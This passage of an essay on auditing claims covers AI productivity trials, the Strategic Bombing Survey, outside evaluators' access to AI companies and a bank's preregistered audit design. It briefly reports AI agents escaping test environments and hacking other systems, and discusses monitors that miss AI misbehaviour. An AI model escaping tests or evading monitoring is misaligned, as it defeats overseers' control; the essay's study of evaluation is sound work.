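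Most of that improvement could have happened even if the extra tumours found with AI were harmless. If the 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found without AI were 73.8% of the total, about 1.8 more per 1,000 appeared between screenings. With the same rate of these interval cancers in the AI group, the 6.4 per 1,000 found at screening would still have been about 78% of the total. The trial does show that radiologists using AI can find at least as many cancers with much less work, which is valuable to a screening programme even if interval cancers did not fall.

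MASAI avoided METR's main difficulty because it randomly assigned women from an existing screening programme, so radiologists could not hold back the mammograms they most wanted AI to read. The comparison group also received standard care, so nobody had to give up a tool they relied on.

However, this result comes from one way of using AI. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, adding AI raised detection by 13.8%. Another study found that AI could replace one of two radiologists without reducing detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines the three studies into one figure but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

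### What trials miss

AI developers release new models faster than researchers can finish trials. Four leading models came out during the biology trial, which cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four, according to METR. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that a trial can take two years or longer from planning to results, by which time the model may no longer be available. By December 2026 the models in the biology trial and in METR's first programming trial were several generations old, so neither the 19% slowdown nor the 5.2% success rate is a good guide to what people can do with current AI.

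Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every new model. He thinks a lack of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost, since adding another model to a trial costs little once a team has recruited its participants.

Evidence on AI that reads mammograms is easier to keep up to date, because hospitals store the images and newer software can be tested on them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past cases. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving 44.5% of them the highest score, compared with 45.0% for the older version. These results suggest that the newer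 version would not greatly reduce the number of cancers that screening misses, though only another trial could show how radiologists would respond to its scores.

Trials also end before some of the most important effects appear. MASAI's results cover cancers found, but learning whether fewer women die would take many more years. METR's trials timed single tasks, so they can't show whether programmers who rely on AI for years learn less about their own projects or get much better at using AI.

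Effects on a whole firm or economy are harder still to measure, because they depend on how everyone else responds. Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs to write a change, but her colleagues can review only ten changes a day. A trial that timed her work would show a large gain, but the firm would still complete only ten changes a day. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a bottleneck of this kind in records from 718 firms. Programmers produced more code with AI agents, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so software output did not rise in proportion.

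Researchers could measure that bottleneck by assigning AI at random to whole firms instead of single tasks, but they would still miss some effects on prices and wages. A firm that is the only one with AI can undercut its rivals and hire more people, but if every firm has it, prices may fall without any firm gaining customers. To measure that, researchers would need to compare whole industries or countries, and it is hard to keep AI out of an entire industry or country.

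## Who sets the questions and who holds the records

The researchers behind these trials chose their own questions and collected most of their own data. The Survey's directors had less freedom, because air force officers had settled most of the questions before the directors started. Outside auditors of AI companies usually have less freedom too, because they see only the records the company agrees to show them.

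Historians disagree about how far this compromised the Survey. David MacIsaac, who wrote the first book-length study of the Survey, *Strategic Bombing in World War II* (1976), judged it impartial because civilians had led it. Gentile, who studied the officers' letters and memoranda from 1944, concluded that a truly impartial evaluation "was never really a possibility".

### How air officers framed the inquiry

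Planning for the survey began in late March 1944, when two staff officers, one in England and one in Washington, proposed that experts study the results of the bombing inside Germany. The Washington officer wanted a report on the "accomplishments and potentialities" of air power, so he assumed there would be accomplishments to report. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, and General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted a well-known civilian in charge so that readers would accept the findings as unbiased. The airmen hoped to use the findings after the war to argue for an air force independent of the army.

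General Laurence Kuter, who was in charge of plans, asked other air force agencies which questions the Survey should answer. The Economic Objectives Unit, a group of economists who advised on targets, suggested that the Survey might eventually help to show whether the country's "allocation of resources" to air power had "been justified", but wanted to put the effects on the German war economy first because the wider question could lead to speculation. Colonel Theodore Koenig designed the Survey's structure that summer. His assistant wanted to assess how much bombing had mattered to the war as a whole, but Koenig argued for "an intensive survey of bombing effects" and against a long study of the war. When Stimson wrote to D'Olier in November, he asked about the importance of air power to military strategy, but by then Koenig had planned an organisation suited to measuring damage.

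Judging whether the bombing was justified is harder than measuring what it destroyed, because it could have done enormous damage and still have been a poor use of resources. McMullen puts the Allied effort at nearly 2.7 million tons of bombs and more than 1.44 million bomber sorties, with over 158,000 airmen lost. An auditor would have to estimate what the Allies could have achieved by using the same labour, metal and fuel for something else, such as landing craft or escort ships.

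The economists had good reason to be cautious, because any such estimate would have been largely guesswork. Gentile shows that the officers had a more selfish reason. They were confident that investigators would find extensive damage, but a study of whether air power had been worth the cost might have weakened their case for an independent air force.

Arnold had already seen the results of a less constrained inquiry. In January 1944 a committee of historians that included Carl Becker told him that bombing would have to be combined with a land invasion to make Germany surrender. When Arnold described their report to President Roosevelt, he wrote that Germany would give up when it could no longer resist on the ground or could no longer prevent the destruction of its cities and industries from the air. The committee had said that both bombing and invasion were necessary, but Arnold's wording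 implied that either would be enough. The only historian the Survey later recruited was the man who wrote its own chronicle. MacIsaac thought it would have benefited from a historian like Becker, apparently unaware that Becker had already worked on the problem.

The airmen also influenced who joined. They first wanted James Conant, the president of Harvard, as chairman, but his superior in wartime research would not release him. D'Olier was fifteenth on their list. Guido Perera, a Boston lawyer who had helped the air forces choose targets, recommended most of the division heads, mostly people he already knew. Muir Fairchild, the former Tactical School lecturer, had helped to develop the theory of air power that the civilians were testing. He briefed Perera and D'Olier on it in October, so the civilians learned how to judge the bombing partly from him.

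Spaatz opposed a British proposal for a joint inquiry. He told Arnold that the findings would shape American defence policy, and that no other country had quite the same interest in that policy. American officers also suspected that the British would use a joint report to justify their own bombing of cities. By the end of May 1944 the two sides had agreed to share data but write separate reports.

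The British inquiry was much smaller. Solly Zuckerman, the scientist who had pressed for attacks on railways before the Normandy landings, was the leading figure in the British Bombing Survey Unit and wrote much of its main report. He concluded that the attack on transport had done most to bring down the German economy, and that bombing cities had reduced production much less than its supporters had hoped. The Americans reached similar conclusions about transport. The agreement is some evidence for that conclusion because the two teams worked separately, but they used many of the same German records, and Zuckerman was judging a policy he had recommended. His report circulated only within government and was not published until 1998.

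### What the Survey published anyway

Arnold wrote in 1944 that he did not want to influence the Survey's conclusions, and that if the air forces had made mistakes he wanted to know about them. The Survey reported several, including the poor accuracy of precision bombing, the failure of the raids on ball-bearing plants despite heavy losses, and the Allies' false belief about the German electricity grid. An air force that controlled the Survey's answers would probably not have let it publish all of this.

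The investigators also went beyond some of the questions they were given. Gentile notes that air force agencies asking about German morale mostly wanted to know whether unhappy workers produced less. Rensis Likert's division examined absenteeism, but it also asked people about surrender and trust in their leaders.

McMullen, an air force officer writing at an air force school, defends the Survey as based on fact rather than bias. He writes in his abstract that he set out to show this, which makes his verdict less persuasive than one from an open inquiry would be. But he acknowledges that the air forces had much to gain from a favourable report, above all independence.

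Gentile and MacIsaac are each right about part of the Survey. Its unwelcome findings are good evidence that the staff reported honestly what they measured, but not that they measured everything that mattered, because readers can't find the results of a comparison nobody made. The Survey is therefore a better source on how many bombs hit their targets, or how much petrol a plant lost, than on whether the United States should have built so many bombers.

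### The air force, the navy and the war against Japan

Major General Orvil Anderson of the Army Air Forces and Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie of the navy both held senior posts on the Survey in the Pacific. Both knew that its account of who had defeated Japan would affect how Congress divided money and responsibilities after the war. The published summary omitted favourable statements about the navy's carrier aircraft that had appeared in drafts. It also called for a "third establishment", separate from the army and navy, to take charge of strategic air operations, as the airmen had wanted since 1944.

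The dispute continued after the summary came out in 1946. Anderson's division produced its own history of the air campaigns in the Pacific, and Ofstie protested that it was meant to discredit the navy. Congress created a separate air force in 1947, but the two services kept arguing over budgets and which of them should carry atomic bombs.

Officers from both services quoted the Survey to congressional committees. Gentile calls its reports "very malleable sources", and the figures for Japanese merchant ships show why. The Pacific summary credited submarines with 54.7% of the tonnage sunk, carrier aircraft with 16.3%, the army's land-based aircraft with 10.2%, mines with 9.3%, and land-based navy and marine aircraft with 4.3%. Army bombers had laid most of the mines. An airman could tell Congress that aircraft and mines had sunk 40% of the tonnage, and an admiral could reply that the navy and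 marines had sunk 75%. Both claims would be accurate, with carrier aircraft counted in each total.

Gentile argues that the two services disagreed less than they appeared to. Both accepted that bombers should attack an enemy's capacity to make war, and they argued about how to do it and who should be in charge of it. If he is right, their quarrel was no substitute for an independent audit, because each side had a strong motive to find errors in the other's evidence but no reason to question the theory they shared.

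### Two audits of the Gulf War

The US Air Force did not commission another study on this scale until after the 1991 war with Iraq. Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force, set up the Gulf War Air Power Survey that year under Eliot Cohen, a civilian professor, and Paul Nitze chaired its review committee. Cohen quoted D'Olier's promise to seek the truth and told his staff that nothing mattered more than the integrity of their work. Gentile thinks Cohen's staff understood the political uses of their findings better than the staff of 1945 had.

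The Gulf War Air Power Survey, published in 1993, also contained findings awkward for the service that paid for it. Aircrews and special forces had reported destroying about 100 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but Cohen's staff found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. They also reported that planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, whereas United Nations inspectors later found more than 20. Those inspections gave the staff some evidence from the ground. But the coalition had not occupied Iraq, so the staff had nothing like the factory records that investigators collected across western Germany.

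The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, evaluated the air campaign separately. Its report *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* (1997) compared Pentagon and manufacturer claims about particular weapons with records of the strikes. The Pentagon, the air force and the main contractor had all reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by the F-117 stealth bomber hit their targets. The GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, and put the hit rate at 41% to 60%.

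The GAO then counted the missions on which the F-117s had dropped no bombs, often because of cloud. The chance that a planned strike would release a bomb was 75%, so the chance that it would hit its target was between 31% and 45% (75% of 41% and 75% of 60%). The GAO still considered the aircraft highly effective. The 80% figure was the share of dropped bombs that were reported as hits, but a commander planning a raid needed to know how many of the strikes he ordered would succeed.

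The difference also affects how many bombs to send. If each bomb has an independent 80% chance of hitting, two are enough for a 90% chance of at least one hit. At 60% it takes three, and at 41% it takes five. One manufacturer had advertised its laser-guided bombs as "one target, one bomb", but the GAO found that crews had dropped at least two on every target it examined, and four on average. The GAO described many of the claims it checked as "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best available data, or unverifiable".

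The GAO worked for Congress and had a legal right to see the Pentagon's records, so it could ask about value for money without the air force's agreement. It still depended on data the military had collected, including a database of strikes that Cohen's staff had compiled, and it had to deal with military secrecy. It finished a classified report in 1996, and the full public version appeared about a year later.

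### Auditing by consent

The Survey's teams could take a German factory's files, question its managers and invoke the president's authority. Their evidence on bombing accuracy was less independent because it came from the air forces' own reports. AI companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave and what effects those systems have inside the company, and outside evaluators usually see it only by invitation.

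METR, which ran the programming trials, has the closest access of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't block their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

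Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping information from the public. Some of it could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company says evaluators can examine this material on the public's behalf and should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

METR's terms with Anthropic had varied widely before this. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see exactly what public readers would miss. METR (2026) worked without pay on a preliminary assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from the company. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models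 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The table compares the two reviews with METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

| METR review, 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access for testing | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
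| Misalignment, October | The company's internal risk report | Veto or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes |
| Research acceleration, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

The review with the deepest access had the most evidence removed before publication. When evaluators see little confidential material, their reports contain little to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR had seen far less for it than it would for the November one.

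Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It accepts no cash from the companies but does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, so a team of six is about a sixth of its staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

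The charge about social ties resembles Gentile's account of Perera filling the Survey with people he knew. In both cases, critical findings are evidence that the investigators did not simply write what their hosts wanted. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and judged the evidence inadequate for the report's conclusion. The power to end access is a more serious problem, because evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism, and outsiders cannot see what they left out.

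OpenAI announced a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within its own agreed scope, so they can specialise, but a problem outside every scope may go unexamined. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication, and even a short delay matters when companies release models every few months.

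METR works with both companies, which should make them easier to compare. It also means that a small organisation's methods and blind spots affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot exercise. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

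### Powers that don't depend on consent

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Without needing an invitation, it can demand documents and answers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

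| | Who chooses the question | What the auditor can see | Who can redact or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within a role that Anthropic offered | Internal tools and information, with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each assessor and OpenAI, in an agreed scope | What the scope allows | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
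| European Commission | The Commission, within the AI Act | Documents, answers and the model, with fines for refusal | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

The Commission can use its powers only to investigate duties or risks that the Act covers, so it could not use them to ask whether a company's spending on AI had been worthwhile. Officials must also protect confidential information, so they may publish little of what they learn.

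The Commission's authority over models still in testing is also uncertain. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. A willing company, however, can let an invited evaluator examine models still in testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed in October, covers both released and unreleased models.

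Even an evaluator with excellent access may have to judge a model by the company's thresholds. Anthropic wrote the thresholds at which its policy requires more caution, and its August report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among recent changes. METR can argue, as it did in November, that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can also say publicly that a threshold should change, but Anthropic decides whether to change it. The economists of 1944 were in a similar position when they raised the question of whether air power had justified its cost.

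### When the public can't see the evidence

Misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to act against its developers' intentions. In assessing this risk, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown kind was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, so a summary that says only that METR agreed with Anthropic would leave out something important. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

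METR's reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review, so METR could tell readers that the unpublished evidence was worse, but readers could not judge how much worse.

Suppose a public report describes ten tests of a monitoring system, which caught an AI system's misbehavior in nine of them. The private version includes ten more tests, and the monitor caught the misbehavior in four of those. The public detection rate is 90%, but the rate across all twenty tests is 65%. If a reviewer may say only that the withheld tests look worse, readers learn that the public rate is too high but not by how much. The overall rate could be 85% or 50%, and the two might call for very different precautions.

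The November assessment gave readers less evidence. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, particularly if you think AI development is already moving too fast. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems twice as fast as last year, but METR's finding was about well-specified tasks, and its analyses gave a wide range of figures.

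Six weeks earlier Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but as far as possible should be able to read the evidence and form their own view instead of trusting the evaluators' scientific judgement. She thinks most of AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR did not publish its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

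Cotra adds that published evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. Redactions therefore harm METR as well as its readers. Gyges says METR is too close to Anthropic. METR's best answer would be to show that its conclusions follow from the evidence, but the redactions make that impossible for much of the November assessment.

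## Designing an audit of an AI claim

An evaluator needs an AI company's consent to inspect its internal work, but a customer can measure what an AI system does in the customer's own business. Suppose a supplier tells a large bank that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software changes, halves the time those changes take. The bank wants to check this before it pays for every team to use the agent.

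The bank and the claim are invented. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a similar case, in which a firm with 5,000 engineers considers a coding assistant whose vendor says it completes tasks 32% faster. In their formula for the assistant's benefit, the baseline can be people's ability before they had the assistant. An auditor who used that baseline would credit the assistant with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. The bank can avoid this by giving the agent to some teams before others.

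The Survey's staff had to rely on whatever records the Germans had kept, but the bank can decide in advance what to record.

### Writing the claim down

"Halves the time" could refer to the hours a programmer spends writing code or the days a department waits for a working change. An agent might halve the coding hours but barely shorten the wait if finished code piles up for review. The bank and the supplier therefore agree on a written version of the claim that specifies which time is meant before any team gets the agent.

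| Part of the claim | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Measure | Working hours from when a programmer starts a task until the change goes live, plus any later hours spent repairing it |
| Users | All the bank's programming teams, including people who dislike the agent |
| Comparison | Teams that keep their present tools, including any AI they already use |
| Version | One model, with the same settings and tools throughout |
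| Dates | Tasks started in February and March, with results by the end of June |
| False if | The 95% confidence interval rules out a cut of 50% or more |

The bank takes start and finish times from its own systems because METR's programmers had trouble reporting their hours when they ran agents in the background. These times can miss a gain in output, since someone who runs three agents at once may finish more work even though each task takes longer. The bank therefore also counts how many changes each team completes, but the two sides agree to judge whether the claim is true by the times alone.

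They also need to agree on what counts as a finished change. Approval by a reviewer is a noisy standard. When METR showed maintainers human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. On the code-sharing site GitHub, changes are often merged without a second person's approval. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examined 2,019 proposed changes by programmers who used AI. The programmers merged about 95% of the changes themselves, and 90% of the changes had no approval from any other account.

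The bank therefore requires approval from someone other than the author and checks 60 days later whether the change is still in use. The auditors add any hours colleagues spent repairing or replacing it to the original time, so an agent gets no credit for producing faulty code quickly.

Naming the version is easy, but researchers often neglect it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked published studies of language models and found that only 21% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. They propose a 13-item checklist that includes the exact model, the test date and the tools available to the model. The bank can fill in such a list once and save the system logs where neither the supplier nor the project's managers can edit them.

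### Who gets the agent first

The bank draws lots to decide which teams get the agent in February and which wait until July. Before the draw, every team lists the tasks it expects to do, and the auditors pick 20 at random from each list. This prevents anyone from holding back the tasks that would suffer most without the agent, the way many of METR's programmers did.

Assigning whole teams has drawbacks. METR considered assigning each programmer to work with or without AI for the whole study, and noted that this would reduce selection bias in the tasks but worsen it in the people, since those who dislike their assignment can leave. It would also make a real effect harder to detect. The bank is in a better position than METR because its programmers are employees, those who wait will have the agent within months, and nobody has to give up a tool they already use.

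Some people in the first group will refuse to use the agent. The auditors keep them in that group, because without them it would contain only willing users and would no longer be comparable to the other group. Suppose the agent halves the time for those who use it, but a third of the tasks go to people who refuse. The typical time then falls by about 37%. The supplier could fairly cite the 50% reduction as what its agent achieves when people use it, and the bank could prefer the 37% because it is paying for the agent for everyone. Both sides should agree which figure counts before they see the results.

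Some of METR's programmers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, so the audit also needs a rule for abandoned tasks. The auditors record any unfinished task as taking the longest time the audit allows, whichever group it belongs to.

The audit must also keep the agent from affecting the waiting teams. If both groups share reviewers, extra code from the agent teams could delay the waiting teams' changes, which would make the agent look better than it is. Giving each group its own reviewers prevents this.

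### How many tasks and teams

The bank compares the logarithms of the times, because halving a time lowers its natural logarithm by the same amount, 0.693, whether the task took two hours or two weeks. The number of independent tasks needed in each group is

2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference in average log time that the bank wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the log times, which measures their spread. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when the agent makes none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

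Software tasks vary greatly in length. If σ is 1, about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical time, and the formula becomes 15.68/δ². To detect a halving of task time, for which δ² is 0.480, each group needs about 33 tasks. To detect a 20% cut, for which δ is 0.223 and δ² is 0.0498, each group needs about 315.

Those figures hold only if every task is independent, but tasks from one team tend to be alike because the same people work on the same software. With 20 tasks per team and a within-team correlation of 0.05, the bank needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many tasks. For the 20% cut, that makes about 614 tasks, or 31 teams per group.

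| Cut in time | Independent tasks per group | Teams per group, with 20 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 4 |
| 32% | 106 | 11 |
| 20% | 315 | 31 |
| 10% | 1,413 | 138 |

Bold claims need fewer tasks to test because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of δ. On the log scale, a halving is about three times as large as a 20% cut, so it needs about a tenth as many tasks. If Barth had claimed that a crew could hit his 15-foot square half the time, ten bombs would have been a good test, since a crew that accurate would miss with all ten in only about one test in a thousand.

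Four teams per group would still be too few. If one team lost its best programmer in February, the average for its group would shift. The 1.96 in the formula also assumes many teams, and using the correct value for so few raises the requirement from four to five. With three teams per group, there are only 20 ways to divide the six teams. Even if the three agent teams were the three fastest, a split that extreme in either direction would happen by chance 10% of the time, so a test based on the draw alone could never meet the usual 5% standard.

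Taking more tasks from each team doesn't solve this. With a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of tasks from one team gives the bank only as much information as 20 independent tasks would. The correlation is an assumption, which the bank should check against its past records. If it were 0.10, the 20% cut would need 46 teams per group instead of 31.

A small audit may also fail to show whether the agent saves time. Suppose the bank used five teams per group and measured a 30% cut in time. The confidence interval would run from a 56% cut to a 10% increase, so the agent might halve the time or have no effect. The bank therefore chooses 31 teams per group, which gives a much narrower interval.

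| Measured change | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% less time | 42% to 57% less | Consistent with the claim |
| 40% less | 30% to 49% less | Claim false, but a large saving |
| 20% less | 7% to 32% less | Claim false, but some saving |
| 5% less | 19% less to 11% more | Claim false, no clear saving |

In the second and third rows, the supplier has exaggerated, but the agent may still be worth buying. The bank has to compare the saving with the price.

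### Registering the claim in advance

The written claim is useful only if nobody can quietly change it after seeing the results, so the bank should leave a dated copy with someone outside both companies. Researchers call this preregistration, and most countries require it for clinical trials of drugs.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) set out a similar procedure for AI in *PREP-Eval*. Evaluators register their goals, design and plan before they run the tests. They may depart from the plan, but they report every departure and the reason for it. If two of the bank's teams merged in March, for example, the auditors would report the merger and explain how they had counted the teams. Carro and colleagues point out that AI companies, like drug companies, have an incentive to report only favourable results, and that leading developers have given little explanation in recent reports of why they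 chose the benchmarks they published.

A supplier could also try many versions of a test and publish the best. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. Suppose an agent has no effect and the supplier tries 20 separate configurations, each with a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40%, and a reader who sees only that configuration's result cannot tell that it was luck.

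Registration is still rare in AI research, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), research venues in the field do not require it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a public database of AI test results that includes a field for a link to a registered plan. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though it is new, so some plans may exist without a link. Independent checks are also scarce, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Researchers who run trials with people register their plans more often, as Hong and colleagues did for the biology trial.

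A company that doesn't want competitors to read its plan can first publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the document that changes if anyone alters a word. When the company later releases the plan, others can check that it matches the hash. *PRML*, a funding proposal from someone developing a tool for this, says that several groups have independently asked for advance commitments but that almost no one has adopted a checkable system. The proposer has an interest in saying so, but the empty field in *Evaluation Cards* supports the point.

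### When the results arrive too late

By the end of June, the supplier may have replaced the agent that the bank tested. The Survey's directors faced a similar problem, because jet aircraft, long-range rockets and the atomic bomb were changing air warfare as they finished their work on Germany. In their European summary, reprinted in *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, they warned against assuming that the methods that had won the war in Europe would win another. They called their results "signposts pointing the direction in which such answers may be found".

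Published AI research often tests models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 onwards that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare each paper's main model with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

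The 10.45-point median depends heavily on assumed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor found a stated test date in only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse. For the rest, they generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Other assumptions gave medians from 3.8 to 14.8 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report their dates may also be more careful about choosing current models.

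Slow publication can't explain all of this gap, because many researchers tested an older or cheaper model when a better one was available. The bank can avoid this part of the problem by testing the version it would buy, so that its audit is out of date only by the months the audit takes.

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that an old result may still hold for newer models. They did not find that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. The greater danger is that readers apply a result too widely. About half the abstracts in their study drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

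A late audit can still help the bank. The contract can provide for a refund if the claim proves false, and the bank learns how far to trust the supplier's next claim. Some audits can also be much faster. Butt reported within weeks of the last raids he studied.

The bank can plan its second audit before the next model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how researchers can specify their analysis in advance, along with rules for which future model will qualify and when to switch to another. The bank might commit to testing the supplier's first new model that passes a set of the bank's own coding tasks. The audit could then start as soon as that model came out, and the supplier could not wait for a version that happened to do well.

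### Predicting effects from test scores

Repeated audits could make up for some of the delay. Benchmark scores are available within days of a model's release, but effects on work take months to measure. If several audits showed that each ten-point rise in a score cut task times by about 5%, the bank could estimate a new model's effect from its score. The estimate would be reliable only if the relation between scores and effects stayed stable.

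Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, provides the best evidence that such an audit might be feasible. In a preregistered experiment, Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do tasks from their own professions with one of 13 AI models or with none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. The experiment related time saved to a model's release date and computing power rather than its benchmark scores, but it shows that researchers can measure gains across many models in a single experiment.

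Other results from the same experiment make it harder to justify one rule for all kinds of work. Models with more computing power produced better work on their own, but the quality of people's work with AI did not improve from one generation to the next. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on multi-step tasks with outside tools, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The participants used a simple chat window, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do on multi-step tasks.

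An 8% annual improvement would also be hard for one bank to detect. If it ran its 31-team audit in two successive years, chance alone could easily make the two results differ by 20% or more. About 15 organisations would have to run the same audit in both years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if AI helped all of them equally. Organisations that want to learn how scores relate to savings will therefore have to agree on a common measure and share their results.

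Hua looked at whether models' benchmark scores are related to programmers' output in their everyday work. In June 2026 an American export control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 people who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. This was a natural experiment, meaning that an outside event, rather than the researcher, changed which model people could use.

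When Fable 5 was available, its users merged 1.4 percentage points more of their proposed changes within a week, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points fewer to 4.3 points more. Hua also studied programmers who chose to switch to a newer Claude model during 2026. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher than the old ones, but in the week after switching, these programmers merged only 2.4% more changes than people who had not switched. That difference could be due to chance, since the interval ran from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

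The share of changes merged is a poor measure of a better model's value. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 93% of their changes within a week, which left little room for improvement, and most were approving their own work. The weekly number of merged changes has no such limit, but it counts a small correction the same as a difficult new feature, and people may give a better model harder tasks. Users also had Fable 5 for only three days before the order, and when it returned they used it for only about a quarter of their changes. Hua's results are good evidence that a higher score doesn't automatically produce many more merged changes, but they don't measure whether each change took less time, which is what the bank's supplier has claimed.

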